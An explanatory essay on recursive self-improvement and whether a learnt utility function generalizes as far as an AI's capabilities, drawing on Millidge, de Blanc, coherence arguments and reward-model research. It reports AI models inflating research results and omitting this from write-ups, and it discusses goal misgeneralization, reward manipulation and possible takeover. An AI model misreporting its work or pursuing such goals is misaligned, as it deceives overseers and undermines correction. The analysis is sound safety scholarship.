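# Recursive self-improvement: do an AI's values generalize as far as its capabilities?

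## What does it mean for alignment to keep up with a self-improving AI?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, including how they make later improvements. AI alignment is the effort to give AI systems the goals and conduct that their makers intend. RSI raises the question of whether an AI would keep those goals and conduct if it became far more capable than the system its makers trained and tested.

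In this literature, "capabilities" means a system's ability to predict, reason, plan and act effectively. "Alignment properties" are features of its goals and conduct that its makers intended, such as honesty, harmlessness and accepting correction. Alignment keeps up with capabilities if those properties still hold in every situation where the system has become able to act effectively. A system that is helpless in a new situation does little harm there, whatever its goals, so the danger lies in situations where it is competent but those properties no longer hold.

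### Learning, generalizing and planning

Today's AI systems get most of their abilities and behavior from training. They are built on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run a network on many examples and adjust the weights until its outputs score well. Generalization is how well the trained network works on cases outside those examples.

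Suppose a learner driver takes all her lessons in one quiet town, in summer, with an instructor beside her. She has to generalize a little to drive on a new street in that town, and much more to drive on a motorway in January. A change from the situations she trained in is called a distribution shift, and an icy motorway is "out of distribution" for her. She will probably still steer well there, but she may misjudge her braking distance.

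Driving alone on the motorway also tests her aims. During the lessons, "drive safely" and "drive so that the instructor doesn't complain" produced the same driving, so nobody could tell from the lessons which of the two she had learnt. Without the instructor, the two aims lead to different driving. If she skids, a capability has failed to generalize. If she handles the car well but drives at twice the speed limit because the passenger seat is empty, her skill has generalized but the intended aim has not. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization when an AI system is competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

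Arguments about advanced AI often picture an agent with separate parts. The world model represents the agent's surroundings and predicts what actions will lead to. The utility function gives each state or outcome a number saying how good it is by the agent's lights. The planner searches for actions whose predicted results get a high number. If W(s, p) stands for the future that the world model predicts when the agent follows plan p from state s, and u for the utility function, the agent picks

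best plan = the p that maximizes u(W(s, p)).

The utility function in the formula has to score imagined futures. As the agent's world model and planner improve, the function will have to score more of these futures, and stranger ones. Growth in capability therefore causes distribution shift for the part of the agent that holds the goals.

Three similar words need separating. Reward is the number an agent receives at a particular moment, usually during training. Utility is how good an outcome is by the agent's lights, including outcomes the agent has only imagined. A value function estimates the total reward still to come from a given state:

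V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In chess, a program might receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Its utility function ranks finished games. Its value function might put a half-played position at 0.7, if it wins from there seven times in ten and the discount is negligible. Many writers use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably, which does little harm as long as nobody confuses either with value.

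The rules of chess define winning, but nobody has a comparable rule for "be helpful and do no harm". Developers instead train a reward model, a network that predicts how good people would judge an output to be, and use its scores to shape the system. In a language model, they are usually shaping a policy, a learnt mapping from situations to actions, with no identifiable separate planner. The three-part agent is a simplification, though much of the argument depends on it.

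### What counts as recursive self-improvement

People have used "recursive self-improvement" for everything from a program that tunes its own settings to a machine that redesigns its own mind. A usable definition comes from Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, who begin with an ordinary learner:

h = A(B, E).

Here E is experience, A is the learning process, and h is the resulting policy. B is the inductive bias, which determines the policy the learner adopts when several fit the experience equally well. If two drivers take identical lessons but form different habits, B is whatever accounts for the difference. In a large AI model, B covers the starting weights, the training objective, the rules for selecting data and the optimization method.

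In most machine learning people choose B and leave it alone while the system learns. Pu and colleagues add an update function U (the letter has nothing to do with utility), which revises B in the light of feedback F on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. With t counting the rounds, the whole process is:

hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ; hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

The first line is ordinary learning. The second is recursive because U produces a new version of itself along with a new bias, and that new version does the next update.

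The symbols distinguish three things that are often called by the same name. In ordinary scaling, people build a larger network, gather more data and devise better training methods. The system supplies only h, while people control B and the procedure for changing it, as they did when they developed GPT-4 after GPT-3.

A system can also edit its own parts under a fixed procedure. Pu and colleagues imagine a coding agent that keeps submitting software patches without testing them. The agent might notice this and add a standing instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first, which changes h. Or it might rewrite the rule that selects its training examples so that more of them show the consequences of skipping tests. That changes B, which affects how later policies are produced.

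Finally, a system can revise how it improves. Suppose the coding agent has been adjusting its selection rule directly from failure counts. It now replaces that method with a search over several candidate rules, checks in trial rounds that the search yields better policies, and keeps it for later rounds. This changes U, and only this kind of change fully meets Pu and colleagues' definition. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system that evolves prompts along with the prompts that mutate them, does not fully meet it because its top-level procedure never changes.

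The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 reserves the term RSI for the full automation of AI research and development, with no human intervention needed. Pu and colleagues allow human approval. An AI that rewrites its own improvement methods while laboratory staff approve each change could therefore count as RSI under their definition but not under AISI's. It seems best to treat RSI as a matter of degree and to ask in each case which of h, B and U the system is changing, and who checks the changes.

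The difference between the cases matters a great deal for alignment. B includes the training objective and the rules for selecting data, which developers use to try to give a model the intended values. When people do the scaling, they can repeat the alignment training on each new model and test the result. A system that can rewrite B could change the part of the process that gave it its values. If it can rewrite U, a safety check on the old improvement procedure may not hold for the new one.

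### A coding agent that edits itself

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a small working example of a self-improving AI. SICA is an agent made of ordinary Python code wrapped around commercial language models. The code supplies the prompts, the tools and the rules for handing work to sub-agents. In each round, the current version attempts a set of benchmark tasks and its results go into an archive. The highest-scoring version so far then reads the archive, chooses an improvement and edits the code to produce the next version. Half the score comes from success on the tasks, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed, with a penalty for running out of time.

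SICA's success rate rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total. The rate was measured on a fixed random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The first version of the agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so the agent wrote itself tools for changing a few lines at a time. Later it built a tool for finding where a program defines a given name.

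The gain is real but narrower than it first appears. The underlying models' weights never changed. A five-minute limit on each task lowered the starting score, and Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early progress to faster, cheaper file editing. The score also varied widely, going from 44% to 27% to 53% in three successive versions. The self-edits brought little improvement on mathematics and science questions, where one of the underlying models already did well alone.

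SICA edits its own parts, but it is unclear whether it got any better at improving itself. The system that solves tasks also makes the edits, so a better version might be better at making the next improvement. Showing that this happened would require a parallel run in which the original version did all the editing, and Robeyns and colleagues report no such run.

Other coding agents have improved similarly. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists DGM, which raised its score from 20% to 50% by searching through an archive of agent code, and several methods that retrain the model itself. Wen surveyed the wider field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but found no unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

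SICA uses a scoring formula to choose which version builds the next one. The formula has terms for success, cost and speed, but none for honesty or harmlessness. Robeyns and colleagues point out that one could add safety tests to the benchmarks. Without them, a version that had lost some alignment property would score no worse for it.

### How far AI has got in doing AI research

Building a frontier model takes much more than editing an agent's code. It also requires inventing new training methods, trying them on expensive hardware and judging whether they worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and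 that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Newer models still fell short of the human result, even though their training data probably included the paper describing the method.

Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out. For alignment under self-improvement, this may matter more than the 15%, because it is a failure of honesty in the kind of work that would produce a successor.

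In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and the figure drops to 1.4 with models from other companies included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration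 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

Doubling the pace of a whole laboratory takes more than doubling the pace of its researchers. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If those two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of the increase in discovery, or roughly four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra guesses the present figure is about ten. That is close to the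 twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, though every step of the estimate is loose.

These findings are compatible with Epoch's, because Epoch tested whether a model could carry an invention from start to finish alone, while METR studied an organization where people work alongside AI, including some AI more capable than any released to the public. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. AI is therefore already speeding up ordinary, human-directed scaling, and by a lot in at least one company, but the self-improvement loop does not yet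 run without people.

### The dispute, and why speed matters

There are three views of what happens to an AI's alignment if that loop closes, or nearly does. Beren Millidge argued in 2022 that an advanced AI's utility function will be a learnt network much like the rest of it, so values and capabilities should generalize to about the same extent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others expect capabilities to generalize further, leaving a system that is highly competent in situations where its intended values no longer guide it. A smaller group expects alignment to generalize further, arguing that judging an outcome is often easier than bringing it about. All three views are compatible with both alignment and capabilities degrading far from the training data, but they differ on whether one degrades sooner.

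The answer matters more the faster a system improves. Suppose a developer needs three months to discover that a model has picked up a bad goal, find the cause and retrain it. If a new generation arrives once a year, the developer can fix the faulty model before its successor arrives. But if one arrives every month, the model will have three generations of descendants by the time it is fixed, and may have helped choose their training data. AISI says that faster research could outrun the work of measuring capabilities and testing safeguards, and that the more of the research AI does, the more each generation shapes the next. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on METR's own tests, that measurement is already under strain.

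The extreme case, informally called FOOM, is self-improvement so fast that a system far outgrows its starting abilities before people can react. It is unclear whether anything like this is near. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the METR findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full RSI could be less than a year away, and he stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck. AISI allows that progress could slow down, and in Cotra's model, ideas get harder to find.

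Slower growth would help only if people can detect the gap between a model's values and its abilities. If a model behaves well in every test its developers can think of but badly in some situation they cannot yet produce, another year of the same tests will not reveal the bad behavior. If Millidge is right, rapid growth need not cause such a gap at all, though it would still leave less time to correct values that were wrong from the start.

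## Why would an advanced AI have to learn its utility function?

Millidge's view that values and capabilities generalize to about the same extent depends on an earlier claim that nobody can write an advanced AI's utility function by hand, so the AI will have to learn one from data. He defends that claim in *AGI will have learnt utility functions*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Millidge admits that he cannot prove it is impossible to write a utility function by hand. He argues mainly by trying to write one and failing.

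### The wrapper mind

*Wrapper-minds are the enemy*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022), critiques the idea of an agent with a fixed utility function and an optimizer wrapped around it. The essay describes such an agent's goal as frozen in the concepts the agent had at the start. A child who loves "spaceships" at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of disordered magnets at thirty. A wrapper mind would have the thirty-year-old's powers but would still use them to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

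Millidge reduces the agent to a short program that repeats one loop. The agent reads its sensors and updates its estimate of the state of the world. It generates candidate plans and uses its world model to simulate the future each would lead to. It then assigns a utility to each simulated future and carries out the plan with the highest utility.

Experience can correct most of this loop. If the world model predicts rain and the sun comes out, the next observation shows the mistake. But the scoring step is a single call to the utility function, and nothing in the loop shows that a score was wrong. The program therefore needs what Millidge calls a utility oracle, a built-in function that assigns a consistent utility to any state. An agent with ten options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible plans, and most of them lead to futures its designers never considered.

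nostalgebraist fears that a wrapper mind would pursue its frozen goal forever. Millidge doubts that anyone could install the goal they had in mind in the first place. He grants that people could still build a wrapper mind with a garbled goal, and that it might take over the world anyway. So his argument gives no reassurance about hand-written goals. It gives a reason to think that a hand-written goal would differ from the intended one.

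### Counting paperclips

Millidge tries to write an oracle for a paperclip maximizer, a standard example in AI safety of an agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The utility function is easy to describe in words. It returns the number of paperclips in the far future, in all the space the agent could ever affect. The difficulty is choosing the function's input, and Millidge considers two candidates.

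Designers could define the utility function over the agent's observations, such as camera images, but they would then have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like, which they probably don't. The agent would also lack object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody is looking at them. If only visible paperclips count, turning away to start another machine lowers the score, so the agent would do best to stay in the warehouse and keep looking at the paperclips it has. The function would also fail if the agent added a new kind of sensor, because a function written for color images would have no score for a radar echo.

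A utility function could address the staring problem that Millidge describes by taking the whole history of observations as its input, so that a paperclip seen yesterday still counts. But this function would need a second world model inside it, written by hand. It would have to determine whether yesterday's paperclip still exists, whether today's is the same one, and how many more are in boxes that the camera never recorded, all of which is the role of the AI's existing world model.

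The designers could instead define the utility function over the agent's internal state, its estimate of what the world contains. This estimate can include paperclips that are out of sight, and the agent can learn to connect new sensors to it. But the designers must then identify which part of the state represents paperclips. Suppose the utility function uses the 412th number in the state, which tracks the paperclip count. After further learning, the agent reorganizes its state, and that number now tracks the temperature of a furnace. The function still returns a score, so the agent heats the furnace. A change in the concepts an agent uses to represent the world is called an ontological shift. It can leave the old goal undefined or, as here, attached to the wrong thing.

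Even if the agent's concepts eventually settled, its designers would have had to know at the start how a future superintelligence would represent the world. Self-improvement makes this harder, because every successor may represent the world in a new way.

In a footnote, Millidge considers getting around this by writing the function in concepts that people understand, then mapping those concepts onto the agent's internal state. He sees some advantages, since consistency checks might improve the mapping and the hand-written function could supply extra training examples. But if the mapping is fitted to examples, the utility function is still essentially learnt, only with an extra step.

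### Translating a goal into new concepts

De Blanc (2011) worked out a mapping of this sort in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, more than a decade before Millidge's essay. An agent's ontology is its model of its environment, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces that model and its goal is no longer well defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent with a model based on classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms at all.

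De Blanc's solution is to keep the old utility function and translate new states into old ones. If φ(i, j) is the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i, then

U_new(j) = Σᵢ φ(i, j) · U_old(i).

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second translation, from old states to new ones, and requires the two models' predictions to match. φ translates a new state into the old model, the old model predicts the result of an action, and the second translation converts that result back. The outcome should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same must hold in the other direction, and for predictions of what the agent will see. A computer search adjusts both translations until the total disagreement is as small as it can find.

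De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five squares. In the best of ten searches, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, and the new middle square was split almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

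If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give that square a utility of 1 and the new middle square a utility of about 0.5, even though nobody had decided that the middle square was half as good.

The example is also easy, because the agent can see the right-hand end both before and after the change. De Blanc assumes that the sensors stay the same and leaves their replacement as an open problem, so the method does not cover Millidge's case of a new sensor. The method is also ad hoc, by de Blanc's own account, and too slow for large models. It does show that a hand-written goal can sometimes survive a change of concepts, but through a fitted translation that could be wrong in ways the designers never see.

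### Where the goal is given: chess, Go and AIXI

Neither of Millidge's difficulties arises in chess or Go. The rules define a win exactly, and the concepts they use don't change as a program learns more. Programmers can therefore write the utility function by hand, and wrapper-like programs play superbly. SICA, the self-editing coding agent, is similar in that its developers could write its scoring formula by hand because benchmark tests define success.

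Millidge argues that even in board games a program has no oracle, because it cannot search every game to its end and has to judge unfinished positions. The chess computer Deep Blue did this with a handcrafted formula, and the Go program AlphaGo used a learnt network. Both methods estimate value, in the sense of the first section, but the rule for what counts as winning is exact. A faster computer could search further and rely less on the estimate, but it would not help the paperclip maximizer, which lacks the rule itself.

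Millidge's standard example of a wrapper mind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. A reader objected in a comment on Millidge's essay that AIXI has no utility function of this kind, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI the same way. AIXI receives rewards through an input channel, along with its observations. It considers every computable hypothesis about where both come from, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected sum of discounted future rewards. It has a rule for adding up its rewards, but no function that scores states of the world. The confusion is understandable because *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) calls the sum of future rewards "utility".

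The correction barely weakens Millidge's thesis. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI does not know its reward function at the start, so even this idealized agent has to learn from experience what earns a reward. But something outside the agent has to send the right reward in every situation, so the setup still needs an oracle, and de Blanc objects that the agent may try to manipulate whatever sends the rewards. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) had already concluded from AIXI's case that an AI must learn its values, using reward only to start the learning.

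Wyeth and Hutter also show how to give an AIXI-like agent a different goal, by replacing the sum of rewards with a function u of the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous u, so a wrapper mind with almost any goal is mathematically possible. But they take u as given, and Millidge asks where it would come from.

A more serious problem for Millidge is that a utility function can be both learnt and wrapped. Developers could train a reward model, freeze its weights and build a planner around it, though perhaps less efficiently, as another comment on the essay suggests. Millidge contrasts learnt functions with wrapper minds because experience can change a learnt function, but it can do so only while the learning continues. A reader of nostalgebraist's essay imagined an intermediate case, a paperclip maximizer instructed to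 learn from people what a paperclip is. It might discover that paperclips are for holding paper together, and so keep both people and paper in existence. People could also easily fool it by calling something else a paperclip.

If a frozen function takes the agent's internal state as input, ontological shift is a problem again. Millidge therefore holds that the reward model has to keep growing along with the world model during self-improvement. This is a stronger requirement than learning a utility function once, because the AI would have to keep learning its values for as long as it kept changing its concepts.

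### Would a capable agent need consistent preferences?

According to an older set of arguments, known as "coherence arguments," advanced agents will become utility maximizers whatever their makers do. These arguments start with the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Holding C, it pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again but has lost three pennies. Capable agents would avoid such losses and so, on this view, will act as if maximizing the expected value of a consistent utility function.

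Millidge replies that keeping preferences consistent takes computation. The number of situations an agent's preferences have to cover grows very quickly as its world becomes more complex, so real agents will be only mostly consistent. An adversary likewise needs computation to find a profitable series of trades, and the agent can easily protect itself by refusing to deal with anyone it keeps losing to. Millidge compares perfect consistency to logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner instantly knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Real reasoners fall short of logical omniscience, but this seldom harms them.

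This reply is right about complicated worlds but proves less than it seems to. An agent that stored a separate preference for every pair of 1,000 outcomes would have about 166 million triples to check for loops, but one that gives each outcome a number has no loops, because numbers are already in order. A reward model gives out numbers, so even a bad one avoids this money pump automatically. It is harder to make the model give the same outcome the same score under every description, and to make those scores match what its designers intended.

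*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes an earlier step in the argument. The theorem people usually cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't mention exploitation. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often violate it. Someone may be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were exactly indifferent between the two, they would choose the egg once the dollar was added.

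Such a person seems open to a money pump too. She might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar short. But she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. So an agent can avoid exploitation without being a utility maximizer.

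Acting like a utility maximizer is also different from having a utility function as a working part. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, observes that any behavior maximizes some utility function, since one can assign 1 to whatever the agent would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. By that test, even an agent that twitches at random intervals is a maximizer, though the function can't be used to predict anything its behavior didn't already show. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments still imply a pressure on agents towards having goals.

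Even perfect consistency would not make a goal permanent. An agent could have one consistent set of preferences on Monday and another on Tuesday, after its developers corrected it. A trader who foresaw the change could profit from it, but the developers might think the correction was worth the loss. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Vladimir Nesov gives a different reason to expect fixed goals eventually. He suggests that agents that start without a fixed goal may later build wrapper minds, because those are the most efficient at getting things done. If so, Millidge's argument would describe a stage in an AI's self-improvement, and might not describe the final product.

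### Do language models have a utility function?

Millidge says that agents that plan by scoring imagined futures generally need to learn their utility function. It is unclear whether today's language models are such agents. In another essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, he distinguishes two ways of arriving at a good action. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer each time, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to answers during training and then applies it. A language model is mainly an amortized optimizer. Its network maps the text so far to a prediction of what comes next, with no separate step that evaluates a utility function.

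The reward model that shapes the policy is part of the training process (which Pu and colleagues call B), and the finished policy can run without it. Any values the policy itself has may be only dispositions spread through its weights, such as a tendency to admit mistakes or to refuse certain requests.

In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Millidge explains why developers might end up with such a mixture even if they would prefer separate parts. An agent that can take on any goal has to keep information that might matter for any goal and plan from scratch each time. A policy trained for one goal can discard what that goal doesn't need and store ready-made responses. This policy takes less compute to run, but if the goal changes, much of what it learnt may be useless. Millidge expects real systems to fall between these extremes.

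A language model could still contain a planner that nobody designed. Millidge thinks planning would be difficult within a single pass through the network, which has a fixed length and little room for a branching search. It would be easier across many passes, because the model's earlier output becomes part of its later input. He sees chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as drawing out a very basic form of planning. When a model writes down three plans and picks one, the comparison could rest on a stable standard that the model applies everywhere, or on a collection of habits triggered by each plan's wording.

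Behavior alone cannot show that such a standard exists, since by Shah's construction every policy maximizes some utility function. A simple function that predicted the model's choices in many unfamiliar settings would be better evidence. Finding a part of the network that researchers could alter to change the model's goals without changing its skills would be stronger evidence still.

If there is no separable utility function, Millidge cannot compare how far it generalizes with how far capabilities do. One can still ask whether honesty and the other intended dispositions hold wherever the model is competent. His argument from shared architecture may then be stronger, because the values and skills would be in the same weights rather than just in networks of the same kind.

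But the argument would lose two other supports. Millidge hopes that developers could correct a learnt utility function after deployment by giving it the right data. If the function is separate, they could do this without changing the planner, but retraining one disposition in a mixed policy may disturb others. He also expects the quality of a planner's utility function to limit its effective power, because a planner cannot choose well among futures it scores inaccurately. A policy made of dispositions has no built-in link of this kind between values and skills, so a coding agent can stop reporting failed tests and still write working programs.

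## Why might a learnt utility function generalize as far as capabilities?

Millidge thinks that pessimists about self-improving AI apply a double standard. They assume that the utility function people intended will fail once a system outgrows its training. They also assume, usually without saying so, that whatever goal the system pursues instead will keep working however far the system grows. But a goal that worked everywhere would need a utility oracle, and if people can't build an oracle for good values, training is unlikely to produce one for bad values by accident. In *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, he concludes that values and capabilities should generalize to about the same extent. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

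1. An advanced AI will learn its utility function from data.
2. It will do so with the same kind of network, and the same kind of training, that give it its capabilities.
3. The network and the training largely determine how far learning generalizes.
4. Therefore, as developers scale the AI up or it improves itself, its utility function will generalize about as far as its capabilities.

The charge of a double standard is only partly fair, though the numbered argument doesn't depend on it. The intended goal fails as soon as the AI's scores drift away from what people meant, whereas an accidental goal has no such standard to meet. A commenter on the essay points out that an agent with a broken utility function would probably pursue some bizarre goal coherently rather than become confused.

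### What the premises require

Premise 1 has to stay true as the system grows, so the AI must keep learning its values. Premise 2 fits today's reward models fairly well. To make one, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single score, r. They then show it pairs of answers, A and B, and adjust the weights until the scores fit people's choices according to the formula

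P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores two points more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time.

The reward model and the policy may therefore start as copies of the same network, but the policy writes its answer word by word and can reason as it goes, while a reward model of this kind gives its score in one step. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. It compares two kinds of value function for training a language model on mathematics, one that outputs a number directly and one that generates text to reach its estimate. The text-generating version was only modestly more accurate on familiar problems, but on harder competition problems its average squared error was less than half the other's. Its feedback also stayed reliable as the policy changed, while the other version's got worse. Although these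 were value functions rather than reward models, the result supports premise 3, since a network's design affected how far its judgements generalized, and it makes premise 2 harder to satisfy.

A network trained in one way can improve much more on some kinds of question than on others. Premise 3 alone would imply about equal improvement, because it doesn't take the data into account. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote for the answers they prefer. With more data, all three models got steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed answers. On questions with checkable answers, the smallest model failed to generalize on any test, while the largest improved on all of them. On subjective preferences, such as which of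 two chatbot replies people liked better, more data didn't help any of the models.

This could be evidence that values generalize worse than facts, or it could come from the raters' taste in style and their disagreement with one another. As the models grew, they gave less weight to length and formatting, which some raters still favored. After a correction for style, the largest model beat the middle one on most of the subjective tests, though more data still didn't help. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found that seven reward models all scored between 60% and 69% on everyday subjective questions, even though their scores on a test of correctness ranged from 59% to 84%. Human raters agree with each other only 70–80% of the time on such questions, so the models may have had little left to learn.

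The WorldPM experiments also contain good evidence for Millidge's view. A reward model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board did about as well on five general tests as one trained on votes from all the boards, so what it learnt was useful well beyond mathematics. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the mathematics model picked the better answer 75.0% of the time and the all-boards model 76.7%.

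Millidge acknowledges in a footnote that utility functions might generalize much worse than capabilities, either because there is too little "utility data" or because utility is inherently hard to model. In 2022 he saw no clear evidence of this, and he thought the shared architecture was a reason to expect otherwise.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives some evidence about how reward models improve with more data. It describes models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and a separate "gold" reward stood in for the true one. The largest gain in gold reward that a model could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. But capabilities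 also tend to improve slowly with more data, so this doesn't show that values lag behind.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine language models that experts, or most people, favored a certain answer to a factual or moral question, and counted how often the models switched to it. More capable models were better at keeping correct factual answers under this pressure, but no better at keeping correct moral ones. This would be a serious problem for Millidge if the moral test were sound, but the models chose the "correct" moral answer only 50% of the time before any pressure, which is no better than chance. If their answers were unrelated to the benchmark's labels, pressure toward the labelled answer and pressure away from it should work equally well, which is what Kim and Flanigan found. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4o the strongest on facts.

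A more theoretical objection is that the same training could make capabilities generalize further than values. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* argues that a network's bias toward simple solutions helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned".

### Three meanings of "the same extent"

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI is right as often on unseen questions of value as on unseen questions of fact. It could mean that its values hold over as wide a variety of situations as its skills do. Or it could mean that things turn out as well when the AI acts on its value judgements as when it acts on its factual ones. The premises are about learning, so they mainly support equal accuracy, but safety depends on how things turn out when the AI acts.

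Equal range would not be enough either, because an AI's values and capabilities can cover different situations. Suppose an AI is skilled in medicine and gene editing, but its values are reliable in medicine and office work. It would be dangerous in gene editing.

A utility function can be as accurate as the world model and still lead to bad results. Suppose an AI planning a hospital's night shifts compares 1,000 possible rotas. Its world model correctly predicts what would happen under 99% of them, and its utility function correctly scores 99% of the outcomes. The ten outcomes it scores wrongly all involve a ward with no staff at night, which never came up in training. It rates them above all the others because they cost so little. The planner picks the highest score, so it leaves a ward unstaffed despite the 990 correct scores. Later observations would expose a wrong prediction, but not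 these wrong scores.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a starker case, in which a superintelligence with every human value except the preference for novelty might make people live the same "best" day over and over. The case shows how much damage one missing value could do, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to happen, since engineers skilled enough to get that close could almost surely stop the AI in time.

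These examples assume a planner that searches widely and picks whichever outcome scores highest. A planner that avoided unfamiliar outcomes would do better, and Millidge uses this idea in his later work.

### The stronger claim

In a 2024 essay, Millidge went further and argued that alignment probably generalizes better than capabilities. He had noticed a remark by Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) in *RLHF Workflow*, a guide to training language models from human feedback. Human raters are expensive, and developers had found that a reward model could usefully stand in for them. Dong and colleagues conjectured that this works because a reward model usually generalizes better than the policy, but they did not test the conjecture. Their own reward model picked the better answer in 99% of ordinary chat comparisons, but in only 65% of a harder set that included subtly flawed answers meant to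 mislead it.

Millidge uses "alignment" here to mean mostly the ability to judge outcomes. He gives five reasons to think this ability will generalize further than the ability to bring outcomes about.

One reason is that reward models are small and easy to train. Developers often get good results by adding a single layer to a capable network, even though, in Millidge's view, they had never put serious effort into the task. But the added layer can be small only because the network beneath it already contains much of the information needed for judging. That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that judging can exceed the network's other abilities. In the WorldPM tests, recognizing correct answers itself took a large model.

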